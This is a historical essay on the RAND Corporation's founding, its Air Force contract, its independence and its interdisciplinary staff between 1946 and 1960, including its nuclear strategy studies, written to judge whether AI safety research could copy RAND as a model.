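# The RAND Corporation and nuclear strategy, 1946–1960: how an independent institute built expertise early, and what AI safety could copy

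## RAND from 1946 to 1960 and the claim that it is a model

The RAND Corporation is a nonprofit research institute in Santa Monica, California. It grew out of a US Army Air Forces effort to keep civilian scientists working on military problems after the Second World War, and for its first decade and a half the Air Force paid for most of its work. Between 1946 and 1960 its staff and consultants wrote much of the American analysis of nuclear war, covering how to prevent one, which forces would survive a surprise attack, and how to choose among weapons that did not exist yet. RAND also became the standard example of a think tank, an organisation that does policy research outside government and the universities. Some people who want better research on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, now cite it as a precedent.

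### From Project RAND to the RAND Corporation

During the war scientists showed the armed services that careful measurement could improve tactics. American Heritage's *The Birth of the RAND Corporation* (1983) gives a British example. In 1941 British aircraft were dropping depth charges set to explode a hundred feet down, on the assumption that a submarine had two minutes' warning and could dive that far. The physicist P.M.S. Blackett and his colleagues found from combat records that a submarine at a hundred feet was almost impossible to locate, while those caught near the surface were escaping because the charges exploded too deep. They recommended a setting of twenty-five feet, and captured German crews later thought the British had a new explosive. By the end of the war every Army Air Forces unit had a section for this work, known as operations research.

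General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, expected the civilian researchers working on the war to return to universities and industry once the fighting stopped. On 30 September 1945 Franklin Collbohm, an engineer at the Douglas Aircraft Company, brought him an offer from Douglas to house a group of civilian researchers. The two sides met over lunch the next day at Hamilton Field, near San Francisco, and Arnold pledged $10 million left over from his wartime research budget. The name RAND was short for "research and development". General Curtis LeMay later remarked that it should have stood for "research and no development", since RAND never produced a weapon.

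Accounts of RAND differ on when it began. The historian David Hounshell (1997), in *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962*, places the planning meeting in October 1945 and says the project was running as a separate division of Douglas by March 1946. According to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, Project RAND began under contract to Douglas in December 1945. RAND's *Our History* dates both the original contract and the first report to 1946. Together, these accounts suggest that the founders agreed on the plan in October 1945 and had people at work by the following spring.

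The RAND Corporation was founded as an independent nonprofit on 14 May 1948 and took over the Air Force contract from Douglas on 1 November. "Project RAND" means the research contract, and "the RAND Corporation" means the body that held it from 1948. Managers at Douglas had concluded that running the project was hurting the company's chances of selling aircraft to the Air Force, because it looked like a conflict of interest. The researchers also disliked working inside a manufacturer. A large interest-free loan from the Ford Foundation helped the new corporation put up its own building. The staff had reached 150 by the autumn of 1947, and it soon included economists and psychologists as well as engineers, physicists and mathematicians.

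### How the problem changed

The Air Force had a war of strategic bombing in mind. Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at RAND, gave the usual definition of strategic bombing in a 1952 lecture quoted in American Heritage: "that action which destroys the warmaking capacity of the enemy". In practice this meant attacking industry and cities rather than troops in the field. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the US long-range nuclear bombers, was responsible for the mission.

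Until 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, so no country could answer an American atomic attack in kind, and the practical questions were which aircraft to use, how many bombs to deliver, and which targets to hit. Edwin Paxson, a mathematician, led RAND's first large attempt to answer them. It was also the first big exercise in systems analysis, which compares future forces or policies by cost and effect and leaves the objective itself open to question. His team considered more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs. Air Force officers hated the result, and Hounshell calls the study a debacle.

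Paxson's team finished days after Washington learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, years earlier than anyone in the US military had predicted. From then on, American bombers could themselves become targets. RAND took up US air defence in a study that ended in 1951. That year the Air Force also asked for help choosing overseas bomber bases, which led to the 1954 air base study under Albert Wohlstetter.

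Three terms that strategists later made standard help explain what had changed. Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect losses greater than any gain. A first strike is a nuclear attack made before the other side has attacked, usually aimed at its nuclear forces. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with forces that have survived a first strike.

Suppose a country has 200 bombers and a surprise attack would destroy 190 of them on the ground. Its threat to retaliate then rests on ten aircraft, minus any that the enemy's air defences shoot down. Buying another hundred bombers and parking them on the same airfields would do little for deterrence, while moving or sheltering the existing ones might do a great deal. The country also has a reason to attack early in a crisis, because its bombers are most useful before they are hit, and its opponent can work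 this out too. Crisis stability is the opposite condition, in which neither side gains by striking first even when it fears attack. Around 1950, however, Air Force planners assumed they would have enough warning to get their bombers away before the Soviets could launch theirs, according to the analyst Carl Builder in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), an anniversary volume by RAND's own staff.

The United States first tested a hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952. A few people at RAND had known it was coming and had been working out its effects since December 1951. Ernst Plesset, a physicist, drew circles showing how far blast and heat would reach, and his colleagues laid them over maps. Fifty-five bombs, each equivalent to twenty million tons of TNT, would destroy the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. The Nagasaki bomb had been equivalent to twenty thousand tons. With weapons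 this large, a miss of two miles no longer mattered much, so long-range missiles, which had been too inaccurate to be attractive, became a serious alternative to bombers. Bruno Augenstein argued this in a RAND report in February 1954, and the Air Force started its ballistic missile programme in 1955.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. RAND's first report, written in under a month in the spring of 1946, had argued that a satellite was feasible with existing technology, but few people noticed at the time. It was plain in 1957 that a rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead between continents, leaving bombers on the ground very little time to escape. Over the next three years, RAND researchers published several books and articles explaining their strategic thinking to the public, including Wohlstetter's article "The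 Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), Brodie's *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), and *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) by the physicist Herman Kahn.

The period in which RAND worked almost entirely for the Air Force ended around 1960. The Air Force's share of RAND's outside funding fell from 95 percent at the start to 68 percent in 1959, according to Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*, and that year the Air Force froze RAND's budget. New customers included NASA, other parts of the Defense Department and civilian science agencies. In 1961 Robert McNamara, the new Secretary of Defense, took a group of RAND analysts into the Pentagon, and in July 1966 RAND's trustees voted to expand into social welfare research.

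### The claim in six premises

Prasad and Schneider make the strongest case for RAND, calling it "the world's most productive research organization" from 1945 to 1960. They credit stable funding, exceptional recruits, work across disciplines and freedom from micromanagement. In *Building the Analytical Infrastructure for Governing Frontier AI Development*, Wallsten (2026) draws on RAND's example to propose a new institute for AI. He says RAND and affiliated researchers took about fifteen years to produce the concepts that made it possible to govern nuclear weapons, such as second-strike capability and crisis stability.

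As an argument for imitation this depends on six premises, any of which could be false while the others hold:

1. The money was open-ended. The Air Force paid for a continuing programme of research without fixing in advance what it would get.
2. Mixed disciplines shaped the results, so that a team of one profession would have reached different conclusions.
3. Analysts could publish, and people outside RAND could use and criticise their work.
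4. These features produced the ideas.
5. The ideas came before there was official demand for them.
6. A new institute can copy the features.

The statements about money, disciplines and publication describe what RAND was like, so contracts, staff lists and publication records can largely settle them, though the answers may still be mixed. For example, Hounshell describes a culture that valued open publication, but also notes that George Dantzig's paper on the simplex method, a basic technique for finding the best allocation of resources, stayed classified until 1951.

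It is much harder to establish whether the features produced the ideas. Wallsten concedes that nobody can know whether the same concepts would have emerged without RAND. His own list gives a reason for doubt, since it credits Brodie with framing deterrence in 1945 as something historically new, when Project RAND had barely been planned. American Heritage still describes Brodie as a new employee in December 1951. Builder, who spent 27 years at RAND, thinks its reputation for innovation owes more to "those who had the fortitude to fight for their ideas" than to the research environment. He describes sceptical colleagues and nervous managers inside RAND as obstacles that people faced before they reached the Air Force.

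Testing the premise about official demand requires separating demand for a study from demand for its conclusion. The Air Force asked RAND for a study of bomber bases, expecting advice on where to put them. RAND replied that the choice should depend on the bombers' ability to survive an attack. The Air Force wanted the study from the start, but demand for the conclusion came later and against resistance. This example therefore supports the premise only if "the ideas" means RAND's answer and not the Air Force's question.

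### What founders can choose, and what one success can prove

RAND had some reproducible features, which founders today could choose to create, and it also benefited from circumstances of the time, which they could not. One reproducible feature is the rule that researchers pick some of their own topics. Invention and Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World* reports that Arnold secured RAND the right to start its own research and to turn down unsuitable requests, and a sponsor today could sign a similar agreement. When RAND opened, thousands of scientists were leaving war work, and its sponsor, the Air Force, had unspent wartime money. The Air Force was also the only service with the atomic bomb, so advice to it was in effect advice on national security policy.

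Many of the features that people admire in RAND depended on both choice and circumstance. Anyone can draft a contract that provides open-ended funding, but RAND's also took a general with millions of dollars to spare and the authority to commit them over lunch. Hounshell attributes RAND's achievements to the timing, manner and context of its creation and to an ethos of independent research, and he adds that no imitator has matched them. A new institute could choose only the ethos and parts of the manner. Prasad and Schneider start out more admiring of RAND and see lessons in how it handled talent and freedom, but they also hold that the conditions behind its success cannot be replicated.

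Sorting the features this way doesn't show which of them mattered, and a single success is poor evidence on that. RAND had generous funding, a mixed staff, considerable freedom, a frightening adversary and a new weapon that nobody yet understood, all at once, so no one can test what it would have done without the money, for example. Admirers also picked RAND out because it succeeded. If a dozen institutes with similar charters achieved little, the charter explains less than it seems to, and historians rarely study such institutes. According to RAND's anniversary volume, the partnership with the Air Force survived its strains because the Air Force had learned from experience the value of an independent view. If so, some of RAND's freedom was a result of its good work rather than a cause of it.

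Comparisons within RAND's history help somewhat. The bombing study under Paxson failed and the air base study under Wohlstetter became a classic, though RAND produced both with the same principal sponsor, so money and freedom were evidently not enough. The shift in funding around 1960 allows a comparison over time. Prasad and Schneider blame RAND's later decline on its growing number of clients, but they also mention the loss of the original scientists and a fall in the Air Force's budget, so this comparison does not isolate one cause either.

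The selection of cases is a problem even within RAND. Hounshell argues that historians have paid so much attention to the air base study that readers mistake its methods and its authors' manner for the style of the whole organisation. He compares this to describing an elephant from its tail. Among the books he says rely on the study or discuss it at length are Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon*, which Wallsten cites, and Bruce Smith's 1966 history of RAND, which Prasad and Schneider cite. Much of RAND's work falls outside the familiar story. In the first half of 1949, the departments working on missiles, electronics and aircraft received 62 percent of the research money, while economics and social science, the departments of several of the best-known strategists, received 17 percent between them.

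## The Air Force contract and how independent it left RAND

Nearly all the money RAND divided among its departments in 1949 came from a single Air Force contract. Admirers of RAND often say this contract left the researchers independent, and they use "independent" to mean at least three different things.

Legal separation means that RAND was a corporation with its own trustees and staff, and that neither the Air Force nor an aircraft manufacturer owned it. Agenda independence is freedom to choose which questions to study. Independence of conclusions is freedom to report findings the sponsor dislikes without losing the work. An organisation can have one of these without the others. An auditing firm has little say in which accounts a client hands over, but it is supposed to report whatever it finds. A company may let scientists in a laboratory it owns pick their own topics.

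### What the Air Force paid for

General LeMay's office wrote the statement of work in 1946, while he was briefly in charge of research and development on the Air Staff. It described Project RAND as "a continuing program of scientific study and research" that would cover air warfare in general and advise the Air Force on "preferred" methods and equipment. A RAND speaker who read the statement aloud in a talk of about 1955 called "preferred" the key word. RAND and the Air Force both understood it as an economist would. A method was preferred if it did a given job at the lowest cost or gave the greatest capability for a given outlay. That definition let RAND compare almost anything the Air Force did or might buy.

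The wording did not commit RAND to any particular study, number of reports or delivery date. Arnold had also pledged the first $10 million in October 1945, months before LeMay's office wrote the statement of what it was for. This is good evidence that the funding was open-ended in purpose. The amount was less open-ended, because once the wartime money ran out, RAND depended on the Air Force's regular budget, and the two sides had to renegotiate terms from time to time.

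The Air Force said it had set up Project RAND to provide "independent objective analyses", the phrase that best supports RAND's reputation for independence. Hounshell attributes the phrase to the contract, citing a memorandum that Wohlstetter wrote in 1960. The speaker in 1955 read it from Air Force Regulation 20-9, the service's own rule about its dealings with RAND. Both texts may have contained it. The source has some practical importance because the Air Force could rewrite a regulation by itself but needed RAND's agreement to change a contract.

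RAND earned a fee on top of its costs. A commercial contractor would have kept this as profit, but RAND had no shareholders. According to the 1955 talk, it used its earnings from government contracts to pay for most of its "private research", the work it did outside those contracts. Prasad and Schneider describe a cycle in which the earnings paid for basic research, which improved the applied studies, which in turn brought in more earnings. Federal agencies disagreed about whether a nonprofit should get a fee at all. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal spending, later found that the Army and Navy generally set such fees according to need, while practice varied within the Air Force. RAND's least restricted money therefore came from a fee that another sponsor might have refused to pay.

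The project first reported to LeMay as deputy chief of the Air Staff for research and development. The Air Force reorganised its research offices in the early 1950s. *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) lists the Directorate of Development Planning on its title page as the office that monitored the contract, and states there that the report's views were not official policy. The directorate belonged to the headquarters staff in Washington, under the deputy chief of staff for development. RAND sent its formal recommendations to that deputy chief, who passed them to whichever agency could act on them.

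RAND also had contacts at senior levels of the Air Force. Frank Stanton, a broadcasting executive on RAND's board, recalled in an oral history at Columbia University that very senior Air Force officers occasionally met the board and that each side sat in on briefings. Around 1954 the Air Force also set up a Military Advisory Group, whose members included the directors of plans, intelligence, and research and development. The group met RAND twice a year to discuss the research programme.

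RAND answered to planners at headquarters, and the commands that flew the aircraft did not control its contract. Strategic Air Command (SAC) could object to a study of its bases, but it could not cancel the researchers' work. LeMay had been on both sides of this arrangement, supervising RAND in 1946 and running SAC when Wohlstetter's team criticised its bases.

### Leaving Douglas

While Project RAND was part of Douglas Aircraft, an advisory council of executives from several aircraft companies governed it. This was an awkward arrangement for giving impartial advice, because the project's job was to recommend preferred equipment and Douglas sold such equipment. If the researchers favoured a Douglas bomber, rival manufacturers could call the advice biased. Air Force officials could most safely avoid that complaint by buying from another company, so managers at Douglas came to see the project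 as a commercial handicap. The arrangement was also a problem for the researchers, who needed technical data from the whole aircraft industry, because competitors had little reason to show their designs to a division of Douglas.

Other agencies later had the same difficulty. Bruce Smith (1967), in *The future of the not-for-profit corporations*, explains that the government lacked the staff for urgent tasks such as weapons evaluation and strategic planning. Civil service rules made it hard to recruit suitable people, and officials feared a conflict of interest if they gave the work to commercial firms. A nonprofit corporation avoided both problems.

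RAND needed capital to become an independent nonprofit, but it had no assets and little to offer a bank as security. In addition to its interest-free loan, the Ford Foundation pledged its own credit to secure commercial loans, according to Hounshell, so banks could lend to RAND without relying on its ability to repay. Prasad and Schneider call Ford's support a grant, but Hounshell describes the terms more specifically. Ford's backing let RAND leave Douglas without asking the Air Force for start-up capital or joining another manufacturer.

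The founders gave the corporation a purpose much wider than air warfare. They wrote in its articles of incorporation, as INFORMS quotes them, that it would work "for the public welfare and security of the United States of America". Its trustees, who came from industry, public affairs and universities, set corporate policy. In 1965 RAND's president, Collbohm, turned down a request for research on teaching because he wanted RAND to stay with military analysis. The board overruled him on RAND's future and eventually pushed him out.

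Legal separation freed the advice from the manufacturer's interests and put people outside the Air Force in charge of the organisation. But after November 1948 the researchers were still working on Project RAND, and the Air Force was still their main sponsor.

### Who chose the questions

RAND's right to choose topics and refuse requests, which *Invention and Technology* credits to Arnold, had limits. In RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), the head of the programme lists among the founders' principles that RAND should determine the subjects of its research "as much as possible". A management committee of the director, the associate directors and the heads of the seven technical divisions reviewed the programme continually. One associate director worked permanently in Washington to stay in touch with Air Force headquarters.

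RAND's early studies began in different ways. The 1946 satellite report was a rush job for LeMay, who knew that the Navy had hired two contractors to report on the same subject. Project RAND's report arrived two days before the Navy's. General Carl Spaatz, Arnold's successor, suggested the work on air defence in late 1946. The Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board consulted RAND, then advised that RAND was able and willing to do the work. According to a 1955 talk, RAND itself decided to put strategic bombing first, partly because many of its early staff came from the aircraft industry and partly because the Air Force had urgent decisions to make about bombers.

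The clearest test of RAND's right to refuse work came around 1954, when the Air Force asked it to study logistics, or how to supply and maintain its forces. RAND had almost no competence in logistics and recommended that another organisation do the research. The Air Force responded with "such compelling arguments that we were forced to reconsider", in the speaker's words, and RAND set up a logistics programme. The speaker was addressing people who knew the Air Force well, and he had good reason to be polite, so the arguments may have been excellent or the pressure may have been heavy. RAND could evidently refuse a request and be heard, but its main client could keep asking until it agreed.

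At about the same time, the Air Staff's principal agencies listed long-range problems they thought suitable for RAND. Most were already under study or on RAND's schedule. The speaker took this as a sign that RAND and the Air Staff understood the Air Force's needs in much the same way, but it could also mean that RAND had been following the Air Staff's lead all along. He did give one example of RAND looking ahead. Its researchers were starting to study how air power might serve in limited wars and in foreign policy, on the view that a full-scale nuclear war was perhaps becoming less likely and that Soviet leaders might use the threat of one as cover for smaller gains.

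RAND therefore negotiated its agenda with the Air Force. Its researchers had more say than most contractors would, especially over how to frame a question once they had accepted it, as in the air base study. But nearly all the questions concerned air warfare, and many came from generals' offices.

### Findings the Air Force did not want

RAND often gave its sponsor bad news. Officers disliked Paxson's bomber study, and Wohlstetter's team told SAC that its overseas bases were dangerously exposed. RAND analysts warned in a 1956 report that well-planned surprise attacks could prevent the United States from mounting a sizable retaliatory strike. Such conclusions were unwelcome to particular officers, but the Air Force could still use them to ask for better protection and more aircraft. A finding that favours a rival service or threatens a weapon the Air Force badly wants is a harder test of independence.

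Polaris, a ballistic missile carried on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, gave the Air Force's rival, the Navy, a claim to a share of the nuclear mission. According to Prasad and Schneider, the Air Force commissioned a RAND study to show that Polaris was inferior to its bombers, but RAND found that Polaris was superior. They cite no document for this, so their account needs some caution. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959) partly supports it. The report listed extensions of the Polaris concept among the mobile systems under investigation for the middle 1960s and after, which also included land-mobile Minuteman missiles and barges. This confirms that analysts working mainly for the Air Force took a Navy idea seriously, but not that they ranked Polaris above the bombers.

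The Air Force wanted a new bomber, the B-70, to succeed the B-52. Prasad and Schneider report that a RAND study challenged its effectiveness in 1959. Three years later, Defense Secretary McNamara (1962) argued against the aircraft on grounds that RAND's strategists would have recognised. He said bombers had to take off as soon as a warning came because they could not survive an attack on the ground, whereas there was little pressure to launch Polaris missiles before making a final decision. He added that the B-70 was far less suitable than the B-52 for airborne alert, the practice of keeping some bombers in the air. His argument is weak as independent confirmation of RAND's judgement, since he had brought RAND analysts into the Pentagon, but it does show that the case against the bomber had reached the top of the department by 1962.

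The Air Force froze RAND's budget in 1959, the year of the B-70 study. Prasad and Schneider write that it did so "presumably" because of budget cuts and its disputes with RAND. The Air Force's own budget fell between 1955 and 1960, both in absolute terms and relative to the rest of the defence establishment, so it might well have frozen a contractor's funding even without the disputes. The timing is consistent with either punishment or a need to save money. The two may also have combined, if officers who had to save money were more willing to save it on RAND because of the disputes.

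RAND kept the contract, so by a strict definition its conclusions remained independent. But a sponsor can influence what people write without cancelling a contract. If managers expect the organisation to lose its next pay rise or its next ten appointments over an unwelcome report, they may ask for a softer version before the sponsor sees any draft. Builder thought that RAND's nervous managers had "some justified concerns" about challenging clients. The reports on Polaris and the B-70 show that managers did not always give in to those concerns. Studies that they toned down or never approved would have left much less evidence, so a list of famous disagreements probably makes RAND look bolder than it was.

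### The Air Force's share of the money

Published accounts measure RAND's dependence on the Air Force in different ways. Prasad and Schneider give two sets of percentages, both from Bruce Smith's *The RAND Corporation* (1966). In the first, the Air Force's share of RAND's outside funding fell from 95 to 68 percent. In the second, Air Force contracts made up 56 percent of RAND's work in the 1950s and work for other sponsors made up 7 percent, which left 37 percent for RAND's own agenda.

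| Figure | What it appears to measure |
|---|---|
| 95 percent, at the start | Air Force share of money from outside RAND |
| 68 percent, in 1959 | Air Force share of money from outside RAND |
| 56 percent, in the 1950s | Air Force share of all RAND's work, including work RAND chose itself |
| 95 percent, over Collbohm's presidency | Share of staff effort spent on military research, for any sponsor |

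The first two sets of figures are consistent but use different bases. Without the 37 percent, the Air Force accounted for 56 of every 63 units of sponsored work, or about 89 percent. That falls between 95 and 68 percent, as an average for the decade should. The last figure in the table comes from Time magazine's report on Collbohm's retirement, which said he had put 95 percent of RAND's "brainpower" into pure military research. This figure is easy to confuse with Smith's 95 percent, but it doesn't measure who paid for the work.

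It is less clear who paid for the 37 percent. Prasad and Schneider suggest that RAND used the profits on its contracts. To pay for all of it that way, RAND would have needed a fee of about 59 cents on each dollar of work that sponsors bought (37/63). That is implausibly high for a nonprofit contractor, and in 1955 RAND's speaker mentioned only "some" private research. More likely, RAND's staff proposed most of this work and charged it to the Air Force contract, whose terms were broad enough to cover it. If so, the 37 percent shows that RAND had quite impressive freedom to choose its research, but it does not show how much RAND could have done without the Air Force.

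As the share fell from 95 to 68 percent, RAND became less dependent on the Air Force. But many of its new customers were other parts of the federal government, so it still depended heavily on the government as a whole.

### Can an institute with one main client be independent?

A sceptic would say that no institute can be independent of a client that provides between two-thirds and 95% of its income, because the staff know their jobs depend on that client even if it never makes a threat. RAND's defenders can reply that the Air Force also depended on RAND, and their best evidence is a dispute from 1962.

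Congress was pressing the Air Force to cut back on defence consultants, and Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, tried to rein RAND in. His deputy, Max Golden, met Collbohm to seek a compromise. Golden reported to Zuckert that Collbohm thought the Air Force had to either give RAND what it wanted or close it down immediately, and that no "compromise was in the cards". After more than an hour, Golden gave in. He told Collbohm that the Air Force, unlike RAND, could not allow itself "the callous luxury of jeopardizing the national interest", and that "with a gun at our head" he was authorised to accept the old terms.

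Both men's words come from the memorandum by Golden, who came back from the meeting with nothing and may have exaggerated Collbohm's stubbornness to explain his failure. The outcome is not in doubt, however. Hounshell says that the Air Force had become highly dependent on RAND during the 1950s and early 1960s. RAND had spent sixteen years learning about the service's operations and plans, with wide access to secret information, and the Air Force could not quickly hire equivalent people itself under the civil service rules that Smith describes. Collbohm could make his threat only because RAND was a separate corporation, whereas the head of an Air Force office could have resigned but not taken the office with him.

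Still, the episode only partly supports the reply. The dispute was over the terms of the contract, not an unwelcome finding. Collbohm also threatened to close RAND, which he could hardly have done every time a general complained about a report. And RAND may have had sympathetic listeners above Zuckert, since its former analysts were working for McNamara.

A more serious difficulty is that the Air Force could not have depended on RAND in 1946, when RAND had done almost nothing. Arnold and LeMay chose to give RAND its early freedom, and RAND gained bargaining power only later. An institute that relied on its client's dependence to protect it would first have to get through several years without that protection.

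The sceptic has a stronger case about the questions RAND studied than about the conclusions it reached. Its analysts reached conclusions that did not suit SAC or, if Prasad and Schneider are right about Polaris, the Air Force as a whole. But the Air Force wanted Polaris compared with its bombers and insisted on a logistics programme. A wider range of clients did not give the researchers more freedom to choose their questions. Prasad and Schneider report that as RAND took on more sponsors, each wanted a different standard of work, some had less patience with its informal habits, and every new contract took more effort to arrange than the old Air Force work had.

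## Staffing across disciplines and internal criticism

The Air Force influenced what RAND studied, but RAND chose its own staff. Department heads received a budget and decided whom to hire, according to Prasad and Schneider. By the end of 1948 RAND employed economists, sociologists and political scientists, although it had started as a division of an aircraft company. This mix of disciplines supports the case for copying RAND only if it changed RAND's conclusions.

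### How the social scientists arrived

RAND inherited the idea of "military worth" from the Applied Mathematics Panel, part of the US government's wartime research office. The term meant roughly how much a weapon or an operation contributes to winning. Late in the war, the panel's director, the mathematician Warren Weaver, and his staff proposed building a general science of warfare around it. Hounshell notes that they never turned the concept into a robust set of methods. Three of the staff, John Williams, Olaf Helmer and Edwin Paxson, then joined Project RAND's Evaluation of Military Worth Section, which was supposed to develop those methods. Weaver became a consultant.

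The records suggest that the section included social scientists from the outset, as the wartime panel had. Many accounts instead credit Williams with bringing them in. In Prasad and Schneider's version, he persuaded General LeMay that the project needed "every facet of human knowledge", and LeMay told him to hire whomever it took. Hounshell looked for direct evidence that Williams had insisted on social scientists and found none, though Williams may still have argued for hiring more of them. If Hounshell is right, RAND was continuing a practice its founders had already seen at work, rather than depending on Williams's persuasiveness.

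The members of the section disagreed about what to study. In December 1946 Williams and Helmer met several consultants to plan its research. Samuel Wilks, a Princeton mathematician, wanted to stay close to hard data, such as the number of weapons available, their physical effects and the enemy's countermeasures. He warned that results would be less reliable the further analysts moved from such facts. Helmer wanted to study how people behave and to develop methods for making decisions under uncertainty. The group settled on something closer to Helmer's approach. Wilks had a good argument, but his programme would have left little for an economist or a political scientist to do.

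Williams and others then persuaded Collbohm to hold a week-long recruiting conference in New York in September 1947. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2012), a biographical thesis on the RAND analyst Andrew Marshall, lists Brodie, the economist Charles Hitch and the sociologists Hans Speier and Herbert Goldhamer among the guests. Prasad and Schneider add the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the screenwriter Leo Rosten. Some guests worried about joining a new nonprofit with an uncertain future, and Collbohm had to reassure them. Hitch and Speier arrived in the summer of 1948 to head new departments of economics and social science. Brodie did not join until August 1951.

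By then the Military Worth Section no longer existed. Its members' differences had split it into three departments, for mathematics, economics and social science.

### Departments, staff and consultants

Hounshell gives the share of the research budget that each department received in the first half of 1949:

| Department | Share of research budget |
|---|---|
| Missiles | 29 percent |
| Electronics | 20 percent |
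| Aircraft | 13 percent |
| Mathematics | 12 percent |
| Social Science | 11 percent |
| Nuclear Physics | 9 percent |
| Economics | 6 percent |

The three departments that came out of the Military Worth Section together received 29 percent of the budget, the same share as Missiles alone. These shares are an imperfect guide to who worked at RAND, because Electronics spent most of its money on contracts with outside firms such as Bell Telephone Laboratories. Even so, RAND was mainly an engineering organisation in 1949, and Economics, which later supplied many of its best-known analysts, had the smallest budget.

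RAND had about 200 staff when it became independent in May 1948, and the average age of its staff in 1950 was under 30. Marshall was fairly typical. He came from the University of Chicago in January 1949, aged 27, with a master's degree in economics, and RAND paid him 50 percent more than his only other offer. His first task was to help Goldhamer find out why the armed services had rejected so many more recruits for mental illness in the Second World War than in the First. According to Schutte, the civilians who worked on military strategy never numbered more than 25, out of several hundred scientists.

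RAND also hired people it could not have employed full-time. It paid the mathematician John von Neumann $200 a month, then about an average salary, for the thoughts he had while shaving. The physicists Luis Alvarez, Edwin McMillan and Edward Teller advised the Nuclear Physics Department. Younger academics came for the summer, and some stayed. Richard Bellman came for two summers, then gave up a tenured post at Stanford in 1952 to work at RAND on dynamic programming, a method for making a series of decisions when conditions change along the way.

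### Mixed teams and hostile readers

Staff belonged to a department in their own discipline but worked on projects with people from other disciplines. The departments let researchers publish in their fields' journals, which kept their standards up and made it easier for them to return to a university. The project teams brought several kinds of expertise to an Air Force problem.

In some teams, staffing across disciplines amounted to a division of labour. Ed Barlow, a radar designer who led the air defence study, drew a flow chart of the problem and assigned experts to each box, according to James Digby's essay in RAND's anniversary volume. The boxes included fighter design, ground radar, bombing tactics and more than a dozen other specialties. A radar engineer in such a team could do his part without changing how anyone else thought. Barlow's study had a broader range of experts than the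 failed bomber study, yet Hounshell counts it as a second failure to find a comprehensive method.

The economist Kenneth Arrow's visit to RAND in 1948 led to a closer exchange between disciplines. RAND's mathematicians were trying to analyze the United States and the Soviet Union using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The theory requires each player to have a utility function, a numerical scale of how much it values each outcome. Helmer, who had trained as a philosopher, asked Arrow how a whole country could have one. Arrow thought at first that economists had already dealt with this, and Helmer asked him to write an explanation. The result was *Social Choice and Individual Values*, which Arrow finished as a RAND report in July 1949. It also became his doctoral dissertation and was singled out in his Nobel Prize citation. A game theorist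 and an economist working separately might each have assumed that the other field had the answer.

The economists also changed how RAND's engineers thought about money. Schutte says the engineers, who had dominated the early studies, tended to see budgets as arbitrary obstacles imposed by bureaucrats. Marshall and the other economists argued that a budget reflects a real limit on resources, so a dollar spent on one weapon cannot be spent on another.

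RAND staff circulated drafts among colleagues before the work left the institute, and the comments they got back were long and combative. New ideas also had to get past "murder boards", panels that looked for flaws in proposals. Prasad and Schneider, who describe these boards, give no example of a paper that one of them improved or stopped.

Hounshell has better evidence that critics inside RAND could be heard. Systems analysis, RAND's best-known method, assumed that an analyst could allow for every contingency, including scientific discoveries, and so pick the best future weapon. During the 1950s a few RAND economists came to doubt this, and Collbohm encouraged them to test the assumption with case studies of how the services had developed weapons. They concluded that weapons development was too unpredictable to plan in detail from the top, and Burton Klein, who led them, published the argument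 in *Fortune* in 1958.

Internal critics could also make it harder to circulate a good paper. In July 1958 Herman Kahn issued a RAND document arguing for shelters and stronger protection for missiles and bombers. He implied in the preface that one research manager was unhappy about its distribution outside the Air Force, and that another colleague thought the paper "undesirable" on the whole. RAND let him circulate it anyway. Builder thought specialists were often the first to attack a radical idea because such an idea could make their own knowledge less valuable. If a murder board full of such specialists rejected a proposal, its author would have trouble telling whether they had found it wrong or just inconvenient.

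### The hydrogen bomb effects study

Late in 1951 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos gave RAND data on a new type of bomb with the force of 1 million to 25 million tons of TNT. A small team worked out the consequences over the winter. In March 1952 RAND briefed the Air Staff, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and SAC on the results. According to Schutte, RAND's vice-president in Washington also briefed President Truman. The Top Secret summary, RAND's *Implications of Large-Yield Nuclear Weapons* (1952), followed on 10 July.

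The summary does not name its authors. Schutte, relying on earlier histories, identifies them as Ernst Plesset, the head of physics, with Hitch and Brodie. James Lipp, the head of the Missiles Department, started with them but dropped out, horrified by the first results. A companion paper, *Implications of Potential Weapon Developments for Strategic Bombing and Air Defense* (Hitch and Capron, 1952), confirms Hitch's part by stating that he directed the work behind it. American Heritage describes Plesset's calculations. The case for Brodie rests more heavily on the later histories, although his *Military Implications of Nuclear Weapon Developments* (1953) appraised the same class of weapons for *Foreign Affairs*.

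The physicists' main contribution was to estimate how far the damage would reach. They calculated that a 25-megaton bomb would demolish houses more than seven miles away. RAND also corrected one of its earlier estimates, which had seriously overstated the gamma radiation from such bombs.

Hitch and Capron compared these distances with the locations of Soviet factories and the homes around them. American war plans at the time aimed atomic bombs mainly at industrial plants, and economists helped decide which industries to attack. Hitch and Capron took 72 plants that made up at least 80 percent of Soviet capacity in steel, aluminium, petroleum, aircraft engines and airframes. About sixty 25-megaton bombs would destroy them all and kill about 15 million people. They then tried to reduce the deaths by dropping the aircraft plants and choosing steel, aluminium and petroleum plants away from large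 cities. The attack would still kill about 7 million. They concluded that the hydrogen bomb would destroy whole areas wherever planners aimed it.

The team also estimated that deliberately bombing the centres of the largest Soviet cities with fifty 25-megaton bombs would kill about 25 million people, if nobody had warning or shelter. This is well below the 35 million that American Heritage reports for 55 slightly smaller bombs. The team may have revised its figures between the first briefings and July, or the two estimates may rest on different assumptions.

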